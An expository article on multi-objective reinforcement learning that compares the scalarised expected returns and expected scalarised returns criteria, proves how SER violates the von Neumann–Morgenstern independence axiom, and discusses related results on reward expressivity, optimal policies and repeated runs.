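# Utility Applied to Expected Vector Returns and the Independence Axiom

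## Vector returns, two ways to apply utility, and the independence axiom

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices with several objectives. For example, a traffic controller should keep delays short and let as many vehicles through as possible, and a course of drugs should relieve symptoms without severe side effects. When the results also depend on chance, one can either average the results on each objective and then judge the averages, or judge each possible result and then average the judgements. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, call the first procedure scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two can recommend different actions. ESR always conforms to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern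 published in 1944, but SER in general conflicts with one of that theory's four axioms, the independence axiom.

### Returns and policies

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé describe a small task in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*. An agent has a limited number of time steps to collect fish and firewood for a feast. Each attempt to fish succeeds with probability 0.1, and each attempt to gather wood succeeds with probability 0.9. A fish gives the reward (1,0), a piece of wood gives (0,1), and a failed attempt gives (0,0). Walking from the river to the woods uses up a step. The return vector G is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. A return vector of (3,5) means three fish and five pieces of wood.

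The standard model of such a task is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a vector of rewards for every step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single number in place of the vector. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, but a plain sum is enough for a short task with a fixed end.

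A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. It may involve randomness and may depend on what has happened so far. With one objective, the agent usually needs neither randomness nor memory of the past. The standard discounted problem, for example, always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*). With several objectives, both can matter. Suppose the agent is still at the river with five steps left. If it already has two fish, it should leave for the woods, since more fish would be useless without fuel. If it has caught nothing, it does better to keep fishing for another step or two. The best action depends on what the agent has already collected, even though the place and time are the same.

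Outcomes vary by chance from episode to episode, so a policy produces a probability distribution over return vectors. E[G] denotes the average of that distribution, taken objective by objective. Averages alone often can't rank two policies, for example when one averages (3,1) and the other (1,3). To compare them, the agent needs a utility function u, which turns a vector into a single number (the reinforcement learning literature also calls it a scalarisation function). In the fishing task, grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so u is the number of fish or half the number of pieces of wood (rounded down), whichever is smaller.

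### Average first or utility first

The two criteria differ only in where the averaging happens:

SER: u(E[G])

ESR: E[u(G)]

Under SER the agent looks for the policy whose average return vector has the highest utility, while under ESR it looks for the policy whose episodes have the highest average utility. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) defines both this way for any function u from vectors to numbers.

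For a weighted sum the order makes no difference. Let u(G) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

u(E[G]) = w₁E[G₁] + w₂E[G₂] = E[w₁G₁ + w₂G₂] = E[u(G)].

When u is linear, the two criteria agree, and one can replace each reward vector with its weighted sum as it arrives and solve the result as an ordinary single-objective problem. The criteria also agree about any policy whose return is certain, because the average of a certain return is that return. They differ only when u is nonlinear and the return is random.

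An example with three outcomes shows how the two ways of applying utility differ. Let A = (4,0), B = (0,4) and S = (1,1), where the components are returns on two objectives, and let the utility u be the smaller component. The agent may also toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. The average return of the coin toss is ½(4,0) + ½(0,4) = (2,2), which has utility 2. Under ESR, utility is applied to each outcome before averaging. Heads and tails both have utility 0, so the average utility is 0.

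| Option | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | (4,0) | 0 | 0 |
| B for certain | (0,4) | 0 | 0 |
| S for certain | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin between A and B | (2,2) | 2 | 0 |

So an agent that follows SER tosses the coin, and an agent that follows ESR takes S. There is a reason for each choice. The coin's average is twice that of S on both objectives, but every toss leaves one objective with nothing, while S always gives something to both.

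Letting the agent choose other odds changes neither choice. Under SER, no mixture of A, B and S beats the fair coin. Under ESR, the score of any such mixture is the probability it gives to S, so S for certain is best. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the ESR agent's choice. With weights w and 1 − w, A scores 4w and B scores 4(1 − w). At least one of these is 2 or more, while S always scores 1, so the agent will choose S only if u is nonlinear.

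SER and ESR also disagree under smoother utility functions. In an example from the survey by Roijers and colleagues, utility is the product of the two totals. One action gives rewards of (3,0) or (0,3) with equal chances, and another gives (1,1) for certain. The gamble averages 1.5 on each objective, so it scores 2.25 times as much as the safe action under SER, but it scores zero under ESR. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, instead use the sum of the logarithms of the two totals. An even randomisation between two lopsided actions then scores log 25 under SER and log 9 under ESR, while a balanced action scores log 16 under both. The randomness comes from the environment in the survey's example and from the agent's policy in the *AETDICE* example. The second case never arises in an ordinary single-objective problem, because a random policy there cannot be strictly better than every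 deterministic one.

SER can score a gamble higher or lower than ESR does, depending on the shape of u, so it does not favour gambles as such. If u were the larger component instead of the smaller, the coin would score 2 under SER and 4 under ESR.

### Where the two criteria come from

Work on vector rewards predates the names SER and ESR. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) addressed how to find efficient solutions, that is, policies that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (Mandow, Perez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas, 2021) built on White's algorithm, a vector version of value iteration, which repeatedly improves its estimates of policies' values. The 2013 survey presented the two formulas together. It called SER the standard in the literature and reported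 no known work on MOMDPs that used ESR, although it considered ESR the better fit for many real problems. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé described the method they tested on the fishing task in 2018 as the first learning method for ESR.

Recent papers still treat SER and ESR as the two standard options. Kim and colleagues call them the two canonical criteria, and Rodriguez-Soto calls them the two main ones, adding that ESR is still studied much less. The usual advice is to choose SER when the user cares about the average over many runs and ESR when each run matters by itself. In *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues trace SER to White and the survey, and ESR to the 2018 paper. They also consider a third option, which is to apply u to the reward of each step and add up the results. That makes sense for something like the force of a collision, where the harm is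 immediate. It would be useless in the fishing task, because no single step yields both fish and wood, so every policy would score zero.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and asked when a utility function could represent them. These preferences are over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Here the outcomes are return vectors unless stated otherwise. Every policy gives rise to a lottery, and a guaranteed outcome such as S is a lottery with one prize. Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. The theory treats this two-stage lottery as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

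The four axioms are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers X mixed with any Z to Y mixed with Z in the same proportion.

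Independence requires that X be at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p above 0 and below 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with someone who prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins that each land heads with probability p. The first pays an apple on heads, the second pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. By independence, this person must prefer the first coin for every such p, whatever prize replaces the chocolate. Intuitively, only heads should matter, because tails gives the same prize either way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, where the part common to both sides drops out.

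Under the independence axiom, a prize that the agent might have received but did not must not affect how it ranks the prizes it might receive instead. Goods can still be valuable only in combination. An agent that considers fish worthless without wood can satisfy the axiom, because a mixture of X and Z delivers one or the other, never both in the same episode.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the average of some function v from outcomes to numbers. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. ESR ranks lotteries this way, with u as v, so it satisfies every axiom for any u. SER also ranks lotteries by a number, so it is complete and transitive, and if u is continuous, it satisfies the continuity axiom as well. But with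 a nonlinear u, SER generally breaks independence, so the argument depends on that axiom.

The theorem is a conditional, so a reader may accept it while denying that a rational agent must obey the axioms. It also does not settle what counts as an outcome. Bowling and colleagues use whole histories of observations and actions, which contain far more than the final totals. Most contemporary authors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), let an outcome include any fact about the chooser's situation that matters to the chooser. The definition matters because a set of preferences can violate independence under one description of the options and satisfy it under another, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes about the best-known apparent counterexamples to the axiom. If "(4,0) after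 a fair toss" is a different outcome from "(4,0) by outright choice", then a table of return vectors omits something the agent cares about, and a preference for the coin over S need not violate the axiom. However, the axiom rules out fewer preferences the more freely outcomes can be redescribed.

The dispute concerns an agent that ranks lotteries over return vectors by SER with a nonlinear u. Its defenders hold that average returns are sometimes what matters, or that giving each objective a fair chance is valuable in itself, and that in such cases the agent need not satisfy independence. Its critics reply that the agent will abandon its plans once the outcomes of chance events are known, that others can get it to pay and gain nothing, and that it would have reason to replace its criterion.

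## Why SER breaks independence and ESR does not

The outcomes A = (4,0), B = (0,4) and S = (1,1) are enough to show that SER breaks the independence axiom. Let u again be the smaller component. Under SER, S scores 1 and A scores 0, so the agent prefers S to A. But a fair coin toss between A and B averages (2,2) and scores 2, while one between S and B averages (0.5, 2.5) and scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the toss with A. This reversal violates independence, because both tosses give B on tails and differ only in whether heads gives A or S.

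| Criterion | S | A | Fair coin between S and B | Fair coin between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SER | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ESR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under ESR, mixing preserves the order of S and A. S has an expected utility of 1 and A has 0, while the mixture containing S has 0.5 and the mixture containing A has 0.

The reversal can also occur when the odds are uneven. If heads has probability p, the mixture of A and B averages (4p, 4 − 4p), and the mixture of S and B averages (p, 4 − 3p), which scores p. The mixture containing A scores higher for every p between 0 and 0.8. The SER agent ranks the mixtures as independence requires only when p is above 0.8.

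SER breaks independence here because mixing in B helps A much more than it helps S. The agent averages first, so the 4 units that B yields on tails count towards the objective that A leaves at zero on heads, even though no episode yields the returns of both A and B. Under ESR, B adds the same amount to the score of either mixture, so it cannot change their order.

### The general proof

For ESR the proof takes one line. The average utility of a mixture is the mixture of the average utilities:

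E[u(G)] under pX + (1 − p)Z = p × (E[u(G)] under X) + (1 − p) × (E[u(G)] under Z).

Replacing X with Y does not change the Z term, so the difference between the two mixtures' scores is p times the difference between the scores of X and Y, and it has the same sign. This holds for any u because the score is linear in the probabilities even when u is not linear in the returns.

Let x, y and z be the average returns of X, Y and Z. Under SER, the two mixtures score u(px + (1 − p)z) and u(py + (1 − p)z), and the common z does not generally cancel. To find when it always cancels, suppose that an SER ranking of all lotteries over some set of return vectors satisfies independence and continuity.

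1. The ranking is complete and transitive anyway, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the agent ranks lotteries by E[v(G)] for some function v.
2. Two lotteries with the same average return have the same SER score, so they must also have the same E[v(G)]. That quantity therefore depends only on the average return, and one can write it as V(E[G]).
3. Mixing two lotteries mixes their average returns, and it also mixes their average values of v, in the same proportions. Hence V(px + (1 − p)y) = pV(x) + (1 − p)V(y). A function with this property is a weighted sum of the components plus a constant.
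4. Both u and V put average returns in the same order. So u must be a strictly increasing function of that weighted sum.

Conversely, if u(x) = h(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and h is strictly increasing, the SER agent ranks lotteries by the average of w₁G₁ + w₂G₂, and this ranking satisfies all four axioms.

### Which utility functions are harmless

"Nonlinear" is therefore slightly too broad a description of the utility functions that break independence under SER. The exponential of a weighted sum is nonlinear, but an SER agent that uses it ranks all options exactly as the weighted sum would. Under ESR, the exponential can change the ranking. Let u be the exponential of the sum of the two components, and compare a certain return of (1,1) with a fair coin flip between (0,0) and (2,2). The SER agent is indifferent, but the ESR agent prefers the coin flip because its expected utility is about 27.8, compared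 with 7.4 for the certain return.

A strictly increasing transformation of u never changes an SER ranking. The product of two positive averages and the sum of their logarithms are therefore the same criterion under SER, though the two forms of u are different criteria under ESR. Taking logarithms does not stop the product from breaking independence, because the result is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the averages, not of the averages themselves.

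The lotteries above expose several common utility functions. In the table, SER applies each function to the average return.

| Utility function | S | A | Coin between S and B | Coin between A and B | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller component | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Broken |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 4 | Broken |
| Number of components that reach 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Broken |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Kept |
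| Exponential of the sum | 7.4 | 54.6 | 20.1 | 54.6 | Kept |

Lexicographic order is a special case that satisfies independence. It ranks options by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. If the first objective has priority, A beats S, and a coin flip between A and B beats a coin flip between S and B. Independence also holds in every other case, because mixing both options with the same Z shrinks any difference on the first objective without reversing it, and leaves ties as ties.

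Continuity is the axiom that fails. S lies between A and B in this ranking, so continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as S. A mixture with probability p of A averages (4p, 4 − 4p). At p = ¼ it ties with S on the first objective and wins on the second by 3 to 1. It wins on the first objective at any larger p and loses on it at any smaller p, so no p gives indifference. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies every axiom except continuity ranks lotteries by comparing vectors of expected utilities lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequential tasks, with safety in mind. Their example is an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe lottery.

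For an SER agent with a numerical u, independence forces the weighted-sum form even without the theorem's continuity assumption. Dropping continuity would otherwise allow lexicographic orders, but no numerical function can represent one over a two-dimensional region. Suppose f did so for averages between 0 and 1. For each value x of the first objective, f(x,0) would be less than f(x,1), leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more values of x than fractions.

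### When the agent prefers to toss a coin

Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y. Independence requires the agent to value a coin toss between them exactly as much as either one. An ESR agent satisfies this requirement because it scores a toss as the average of its two prizes' scores, so a toss never scores higher than the better prize.

An SER agent values a coin toss between X and Y at the utility of the midpoint of their average returns. If u is strictly concave and the average returns differ, this utility exceeds the average of the utilities of X and Y, so an agent indifferent between X and Y strictly prefers the toss to either. Using the smaller component as u has the same effect on A and B, although that function is concave but not strictly so. A strictly convex u has the opposite effect. With the sum of squares, A and B each have a utility of 16 and the toss has a utility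 of 8, so the agent prefers either one to the toss.

Independence requires the indifference curves, which join average returns of equal utility, to be straight and parallel. The product of two positive averages is not concave, but its indifference curves bow towards the origin (economists call such functions quasi-concave), so the agent still prefers a coin flip between two equally good options to either one alone. The exponential of a sum is convex, but its indifference curves are straight, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid such a coin flip.

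In a deterministic task from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent may prefer or avoid randomising, depending on its utility function. The agent first collects (1,0) and then chooses between (2,20) and (3,1), for a total of (3,20) or (4,1). A Chebyshev utility function penalises the largest weighted distance from a target. With the target (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19, the two totals score −0.5 and −1. Choosing (2,20) with probability ¾ gives an expected total of (3.25, 15.25), which scores −0.25 and so beats either sure choice. The convex utility function √(x² + 1) + y/20 scores the two totals at about 4.16 and 4.17, and every randomisation between them scores less than the better one.

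### Independence, ex ante Pareto and nonlinear trade-offs

However, ESR conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that a lottery with a higher expected return on every objective is better. It ranks S above the coin toss between A and B, even though the toss's expected returns are all higher.

No other criterion can avoid both drawbacks while still ranking S above A and above B. Suppose an agent has those two preferences and satisfies independence and transitivity.

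1. It prefers S to A. Mixing both with S, it prefers S for certain to a coin toss between A and S.
2. It prefers S to B. Mixing both with A, it prefers a coin toss between A and S to a coin toss between A and B.
3. By transitivity, it prefers S for certain to a coin toss between A and B.

Ex ante Pareto requires the opposite preference. Independence, ex ante Pareto and a preference for S over both lopsided outcomes can't all hold, even without assuming continuity or a utility function. SER gives up independence, ESR gives up ex ante Pareto, and no weighted sum can rank S above both lopsided outcomes.

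Continuity extends the conflict to every nonlinear trade-off, as long as the outcomes leave room for small improvements on all objectives. If the agent strictly preferred one of two lotteries with equal average returns, ex ante Pareto would still require it to switch to the other once that other lottery improved on every objective, however slightly. Continuity rules out such an abrupt switch. So the agent must be indifferent between lotteries with equal averages, and steps 2 and 3 of the general proof then lead to a weighted sum.

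John Harsanyi reached this conclusion in welfare economics in 1955, with people in place of objectives. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates his theorem. Suppose each person in a group, and the group itself, has a utility function over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose also that whenever two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they give the group the same expected utility. Then the group's utility function must be a linear combination of the individual ones. The theorem supports adding up utilities if one accepts its premises, but a reader who rejects the conclusion can equally use it as a reason to doubt one of them. Peter Diamond, for instance, objected that a society may reasonably break independence to give people equal chances.

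The analogy between people and objectives is imperfect because, in Harsanyi's theorem, each person's utility already reflects that person's attitude to risk, so its expected value is what the person cares about, whereas a return on an objective is only a quantity, such as a number of fish. A certain two fish and an even chance of four or none have the same average, but they need not be equally good for someone who cares only about fish. Ex ante Pareto applied to returns requires that only the average matter, so it is a stronger premise than ex ante Pareto applied to people's utilities.

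### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. They ask when a single reward function, which assigns one number to each state and action, can replace several. The replacement must keep the environment and discount factor the same and rank all policies as the multi-objective criterion does. Agreement on the best policy alone would be too easy a test, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. It would also be of limited use, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

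By their Theorem 1, if any single reward function passes this test, a weighted sum of the original rewards also passes it. The proof describes each policy by how often, on average and after discounting, it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return on any reward is a linear function of these frequencies. If the new reward's ranking depends only on the original expected returns, two policies that match on those returns must also have the same expected return on the new reward. The achievable frequencies fill a solid region of the space they span, so this restriction extends to the whole space. A linear function that is constant wherever several others are constant must be a weighted sum of them, possibly plus a constant.

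The result does not follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's condition covers every distribution over a finite set of outcomes, but the policies available in one environment produce only some distributions, and there may be infinitely many possible histories. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem fails in general when both of these differences are present.

From Theorem 1 they derive that no single reward function can express the following criteria, apart from degenerate cases:

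- Lexicographic order, if at least two of the rewards rank policies in ways that are neither trivial, identical nor exactly opposite.
- The smallest expected return, unless the same objective has the smallest one under every policy.
- The number of thresholds that the expected returns reach, if some policy reaches a threshold that another misses.
- The expected return on one objective subject to a minimum on another, unless all policies or none meet the minimum, or the two rewards rank policies identically.

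The rule for the smallest expected return needs one more exception. If the second reward is always twice the first, the smaller of the two expected returns increases with the first expected return, even where both are negative, so the first reward alone gives the right ranking.

These results concern what reward functions can express, and a criterion that no reward function can express need not violate independence. Lexicographic order is on the list only because it violates continuity. ESR criteria with a nonlinear u satisfy all four axioms, yet reward functions cannot express most of them either. By Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2, if two reward functions rank all conceivable histories alike and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only in scale and starting point. So no reward function can have a return equal to the logarithm of the original return, for example, or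 to any of the usual risk-averse utilities of it. An agent that prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing may be rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. But its preference depends on the total, and a reward given at each step cannot depend on what the agent has already accumulated unless the state records it.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares SER and ESR directly, along with 15 other ways of specifying an objective. It calls SER "outer" and ESR "inner", for where u appears in the formula. Even with a single reward, an outer nonlinear function can represent an agent that wants a certain history to occur with a probability of at least 0.5 and does not care about any probability beyond that. An ESR agent cannot have this goal, because if it values the history more than the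 alternatives, it always wants a higher probability. The goal also breaks independence. The agent prefers a policy that succeeds with probability 0.6 to one that succeeds with probability 0.4, but mixing each evenly with certain failure lowers the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent is then indifferent.

Subramani and colleagues also prove that SER can reproduce every ESR ranking of policies that depend only on the current state. They do this by introducing a separate objective for each possible transition from one state to another. The expected returns give how often the policy makes each transition, which for these policies determines the probability of every history. An SER utility function can therefore assign any score to any such lottery. This does not contradict the theorem about weighted sums, because most of the mixtures that independence compares are not available within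 this set of policies. Tossing a coin once at the start and then following one of two such policies generally requires memory of the toss. The method also needs a very large number of objectives, which Subramani and colleagues note may be infeasible to optimise.

Their appendix shows that if only finitely many histories are possible, any ranking of lotteries over histories that ESR cannot express must violate continuity or independence. This includes the additional rankings that SER can express. They conclude that someone who accepts both axioms may have little to gain from the more expressive criteria.

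### When a best policy exists

A complete ranking of policies may still have no best policy. For SER, Rodriguez-Soto proves that a best policy from any starting state exists whenever u is continuous and the MOMDP is finite. The average returns that policies can achieve form a polytope, a closed and bounded shape with flat sides, and a continuous function attains a maximum on such a set. The best policy may have to randomise, but it needs no memory, because some memoryless policy achieves the same average return from that state.

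Under SER, an optimal policy may not exist if u is discontinuous. Suppose one action returns (1,0), another returns (0,1), and utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. Choosing the first action with probability p > 0 and the second otherwise gives a utility of 2 − p/2. This rises as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and utility falls to 1, so no p is best. A discontinuous u can also rule out an optimal policy under ESR. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the agent must eventually take a low-reward action but always gains by delaying it one more step.

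The two criteria differ in whether the best policy needs memory. Suppose the agent chooses between (1,0) and (0,1) at every step forever, each reward counts half as much as the one before, and u is the smaller component of the total. The two components always add up to 2, so u can't exceed 1. Under SER, tossing a fair coin at each step achieves this maximum, because the average return is (1,1). Under ESR the coin does worse, because most episodes give unequal totals. The agent can instead reach the maximum by taking (1,0) once and (0,1) from then on, which yields exactly (1,1) every time, since ½ + ¼ + … = 1. No memoryless policy can match this under ESR. Rodriguez-Soto states, subject to an unproved assumption, that a continuous u always has a memoryless ESR-optimal policy, but the proof compares memoryless policies only with one another, not with policies that use memory.

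Rodriguez-Soto also asks for a single policy that is best from every state at once, judging each state by the returns still to come. Under SER, such a policy always exists if u is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, the same family that satisfies independence. A smooth and strictly increasing u is not enough in general. Under ESR, the guarantee covers only weighted sums, with or without an added constant. For other functions, such a policy may not exist even with one objective. In one example, the agent earns 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. With a suitable u, the gamble has the higher expected utility from the start, 300 to 290, but the certain 19 has the higher expected utility from the second step, 181 to 155. This reversal does not violate independence, because the second evaluation leaves out the 10 already earned. An agent that counts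 it prefers the gamble at both points.

Rodriguez-Soto requires a utility function only to pick out the same best policies as the preference it represents, not to reproduce the whole ranking. For example, in a task that offers (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the weighted sum 10x + y selects (1,1), as lexicographic order does, but it cannot reproduce the lexicographic ranking of all randomised policies. According to Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 12, a suitable function exists under either criterion for any complete and transitive preference that has a best policy at each state.

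The SER half of the theorem is sound, because one can give the best average return at each state a high utility and every other average a low one. The ESR half does not hold for utility functions defined on return vectors. Its proof assigns an expected utility to each lottery separately, but the utilities of the outcomes fix the expected utility of every lottery. Suppose an agent can choose only A, B or some randomisation between them, and likes a fair coin flip between them best. Under ESR, a policy that chooses A with probability p scores pu(A) + (1 − p)u(B). This is linear in p, so either one of the sure choices is best or all policies are equally good, and no u makes the coin flip the only best policy.

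## The case for expected returns when a policy runs many times

An agent may like a fair coin flip between A and B best because it will face the choice many times and the returns add up. After a hundred flips it will have roughly equal numbers of As and Bs, so its average return per run will be close to (2,2), while a hundred runs of S average only (1,1). Most researchers who use SER defend it on these grounds, as does *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Roijers and colleagues say SER suits a policy that the same user runs many times, so that the return accumulates across episodes. They recommend ESR if the policy will run only a few times or serves a different user each time (the usual example is a patient choosing a treatment).

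Rodriguez-Soto gives the example of a navigation system that picks a commuter's route every day. The commuter cares little about any single trip and wants a low average travel time over months or years. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) also uses commuting as an example. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that processes large numbers of videos on its servers each day and cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency.

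The commuter example favours SER only if the commuter has a second objective. Someone who wants only the lowest average travel time has a linear utility function, so both criteria pick the same route. Suppose the commuter also has a monthly budget for tolls. One expensive day then does no harm if the month's total stays within budget, but a utility function applied to each day separately would still penalise it.

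### The value of N runs

Let the agent toss a new fair coin in each of N runs, taking A on heads and B on tails, and let its utility be the smaller component of its average return. If K of the tosses land heads, the average return is (4K/N, 4 − 4K/N). Its smaller component is 2 − 4|K/N − ½|, so the expected utility is

2 − 4E|K/N − ½|.

C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N tosses. For even N, writing out the expectation and using k·C(N,k) = N·C(N − 1, k − 1) gives E|K/N − ½| = q/2, where q = C(N, N/2)/2ᴺ is the probability of getting equal numbers of heads and tails. The expected utility is therefore 2 − 2q, which is 1 for two runs (q = ½) and 1.25 for four runs (q = ⅜).

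| Number of runs | Expected utility, smaller component | Expected utility, product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 3.96 |
| SER score | 2 | 4 |

S scores 1 in both columns no matter how many times the agent runs it. When utility is the smaller component, S is better than the coin for one run, equal to it for two or three, and worse for four or more.

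The expected utility approaches 2 slowly. For large N, q is about √(2/(πN)), so the shortfall is about 1.6/√N. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many runs, and getting within 0.01 of 2 takes about 25,000. With the product as the utility, the shortfall shrinks faster and is exactly 4/N. The product curves smoothly around (2,2), so small imbalances barely lower it, whereas the smaller component has a kink there and falls in proportion to any imbalance.

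### SER as a limit of expected utility

The same reasoning works for any policy whose runs are independent. Let G₁, …, G_N be the return vectors of N runs. The expected utility of their average is

E[u((G₁ + … + G_N)/N)].

With one run, the expected utility of the average return is the ESR score. As the number of runs N grows, the law of large numbers makes the average return almost certain to be close to E[G]. If the returns are bounded and u is continuous, the expected utility of the average therefore approaches u(E[G]), the SER score.

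For every N, the formula is an ordinary expected utility whose outcomes are whole series of runs. An agent that maximises it satisfies all four axioms when choosing between lotteries over series. SER approximates this agent's ranking of policies, so preferring the coin to S need not be irrational.

This is consistent with the proof that SER breaks independence, because the two results concern different mixtures. When outcomes are whole series, a mixture of "always A" and "always B" is a single coin toss at the start that decides every run. This mixture scores 0, while the same mixture of "always S" and "always B" scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the mixture with S, just as it prefers S to A. The SER agent reverses its preference between the mixtures when it tosses a new coin in every run. Those tosses produce series containing both A and B, which no mixture of "always A" and "always B" contains.

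The argument also depends on u being continuous. If u counts the components of the average return that reach 2, SER gives the coin a score of 2, since both expected returns are exactly 2. But in a series of runs, one component falls short unless heads and tails tie. Ties become less likely as the number of runs grows, so the expected utility approaches 1.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state, of which SER is a special case. They show that, with high probability, an agent that optimises for infinitely many runs but gets only n has a loss at most proportional to 1/√n. The constant of proportionality grows with the length of the episode, the number of states and the steepness of the objective. This is an upper bound, and a particular task may involve no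 loss. But they consider the problem serious when n is small, as with a trading strategy that an investor can deploy only once, or a robot that engineers train in a simulator and then judge on a single real episode.

The gap between N runs and infinitely many also has a lower bound. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that if the cost function curves everywhere at least as much as some fixed quadratic, the gap is at least a constant times the variance of a single run, divided by N. The product in the table has a gap of this order.

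They also show that one long run can't replace many. In their example, the agent's first action sends it at random to one of two states, where it stays forever. The agent sees only one of these states however long the run lasts, so its experience never approaches the average over both.

### Whether the returns add up

Repetition favours SER only if a surplus in one run can make up for a shortage in another. Suppose instead that each run has its own utility and the user cares about the sum. The average utility per run then has expectation E[u(G)] for every N, and over many runs it is almost certain to be close to that value. So the law of large numbers supports ESR just as well. A hundred coin tosses for a hundred different users leave every user with nothing on one objective, even though the average return across users is close to (2,2).

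The video company example shows that this can be true of one objective and false of another. The company's electricity bill depends on the total power used for all videos, so jobs that use little power offset jobs that use a lot. But if each customer waits for a single video, low latency for one customer doesn't make up for high latency for another. Mertens and colleagues themselves note that when companies fill customers' orders, a low average time keeps costs down, but a few very long waits can lead to bad reviews and damage the company's reputation.

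If returns do add up and the agent can choose A or B directly, it can alternate between them instead of tossing a coin. Two runs then average (2,2), which gives a utility of 2 with certainty, whereas tossing a coin for each run gives an expected utility of only 1. SER gives the right proportions of A and B, but randomising is a crude way to achieve them. However, alternating requires memory from one run to the next, and it is impossible when the environment supplies the randomness, as in the survey's example of an action that yields (3,0) or (0,3) by chance.

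### Several timescales in one problem

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can call for applying utility at several levels at once. Their example is a company whose workers handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day can cause immediate harm, a moderate total over a month can cause a different harm, and small doses over years can cause chronic illness. They match these three harms, in order, to utility applied to each step, to each episode (ESR) and to the expected return (SER).

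In the simulation by Mertens and colleagues, three employees divide three tasks between them every day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill, plus random noise, with a minimum of zero. Each employee's dose is a separate objective. The utility functions are S-shaped curves, summed over the three employees, that drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around a dose of 25 for a day or 400 for a month. The researchers trained one policy for each criterion and a fourth for the product of all three utilities, using a different learning algorithm for each policy and three random seeds.

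The ESR policy rotated the tasks and kept everyone's monthly exposure around 400, sometimes exceeding the daily limit. The SER policy rotated the first two employees to keep them below 400 but did not protect the third, who is the least skilled. Mertens and colleagues had expected SER to spread the exposure evenly. The policy trained on daily utility mostly left people on the tasks that suited their skills. The combined policy put the third employee on the most toxic task even more often than the SER policy did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't handle several timescales together and that this employer needs more staff or better protection.

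The formulas support the point about staff. Each employee's dose divided by one minus that employee's skill equals the toxicity of the task, and the three toxicities always add up to 105 a day, so no schedule can keep all three average monthly totals below about 406.

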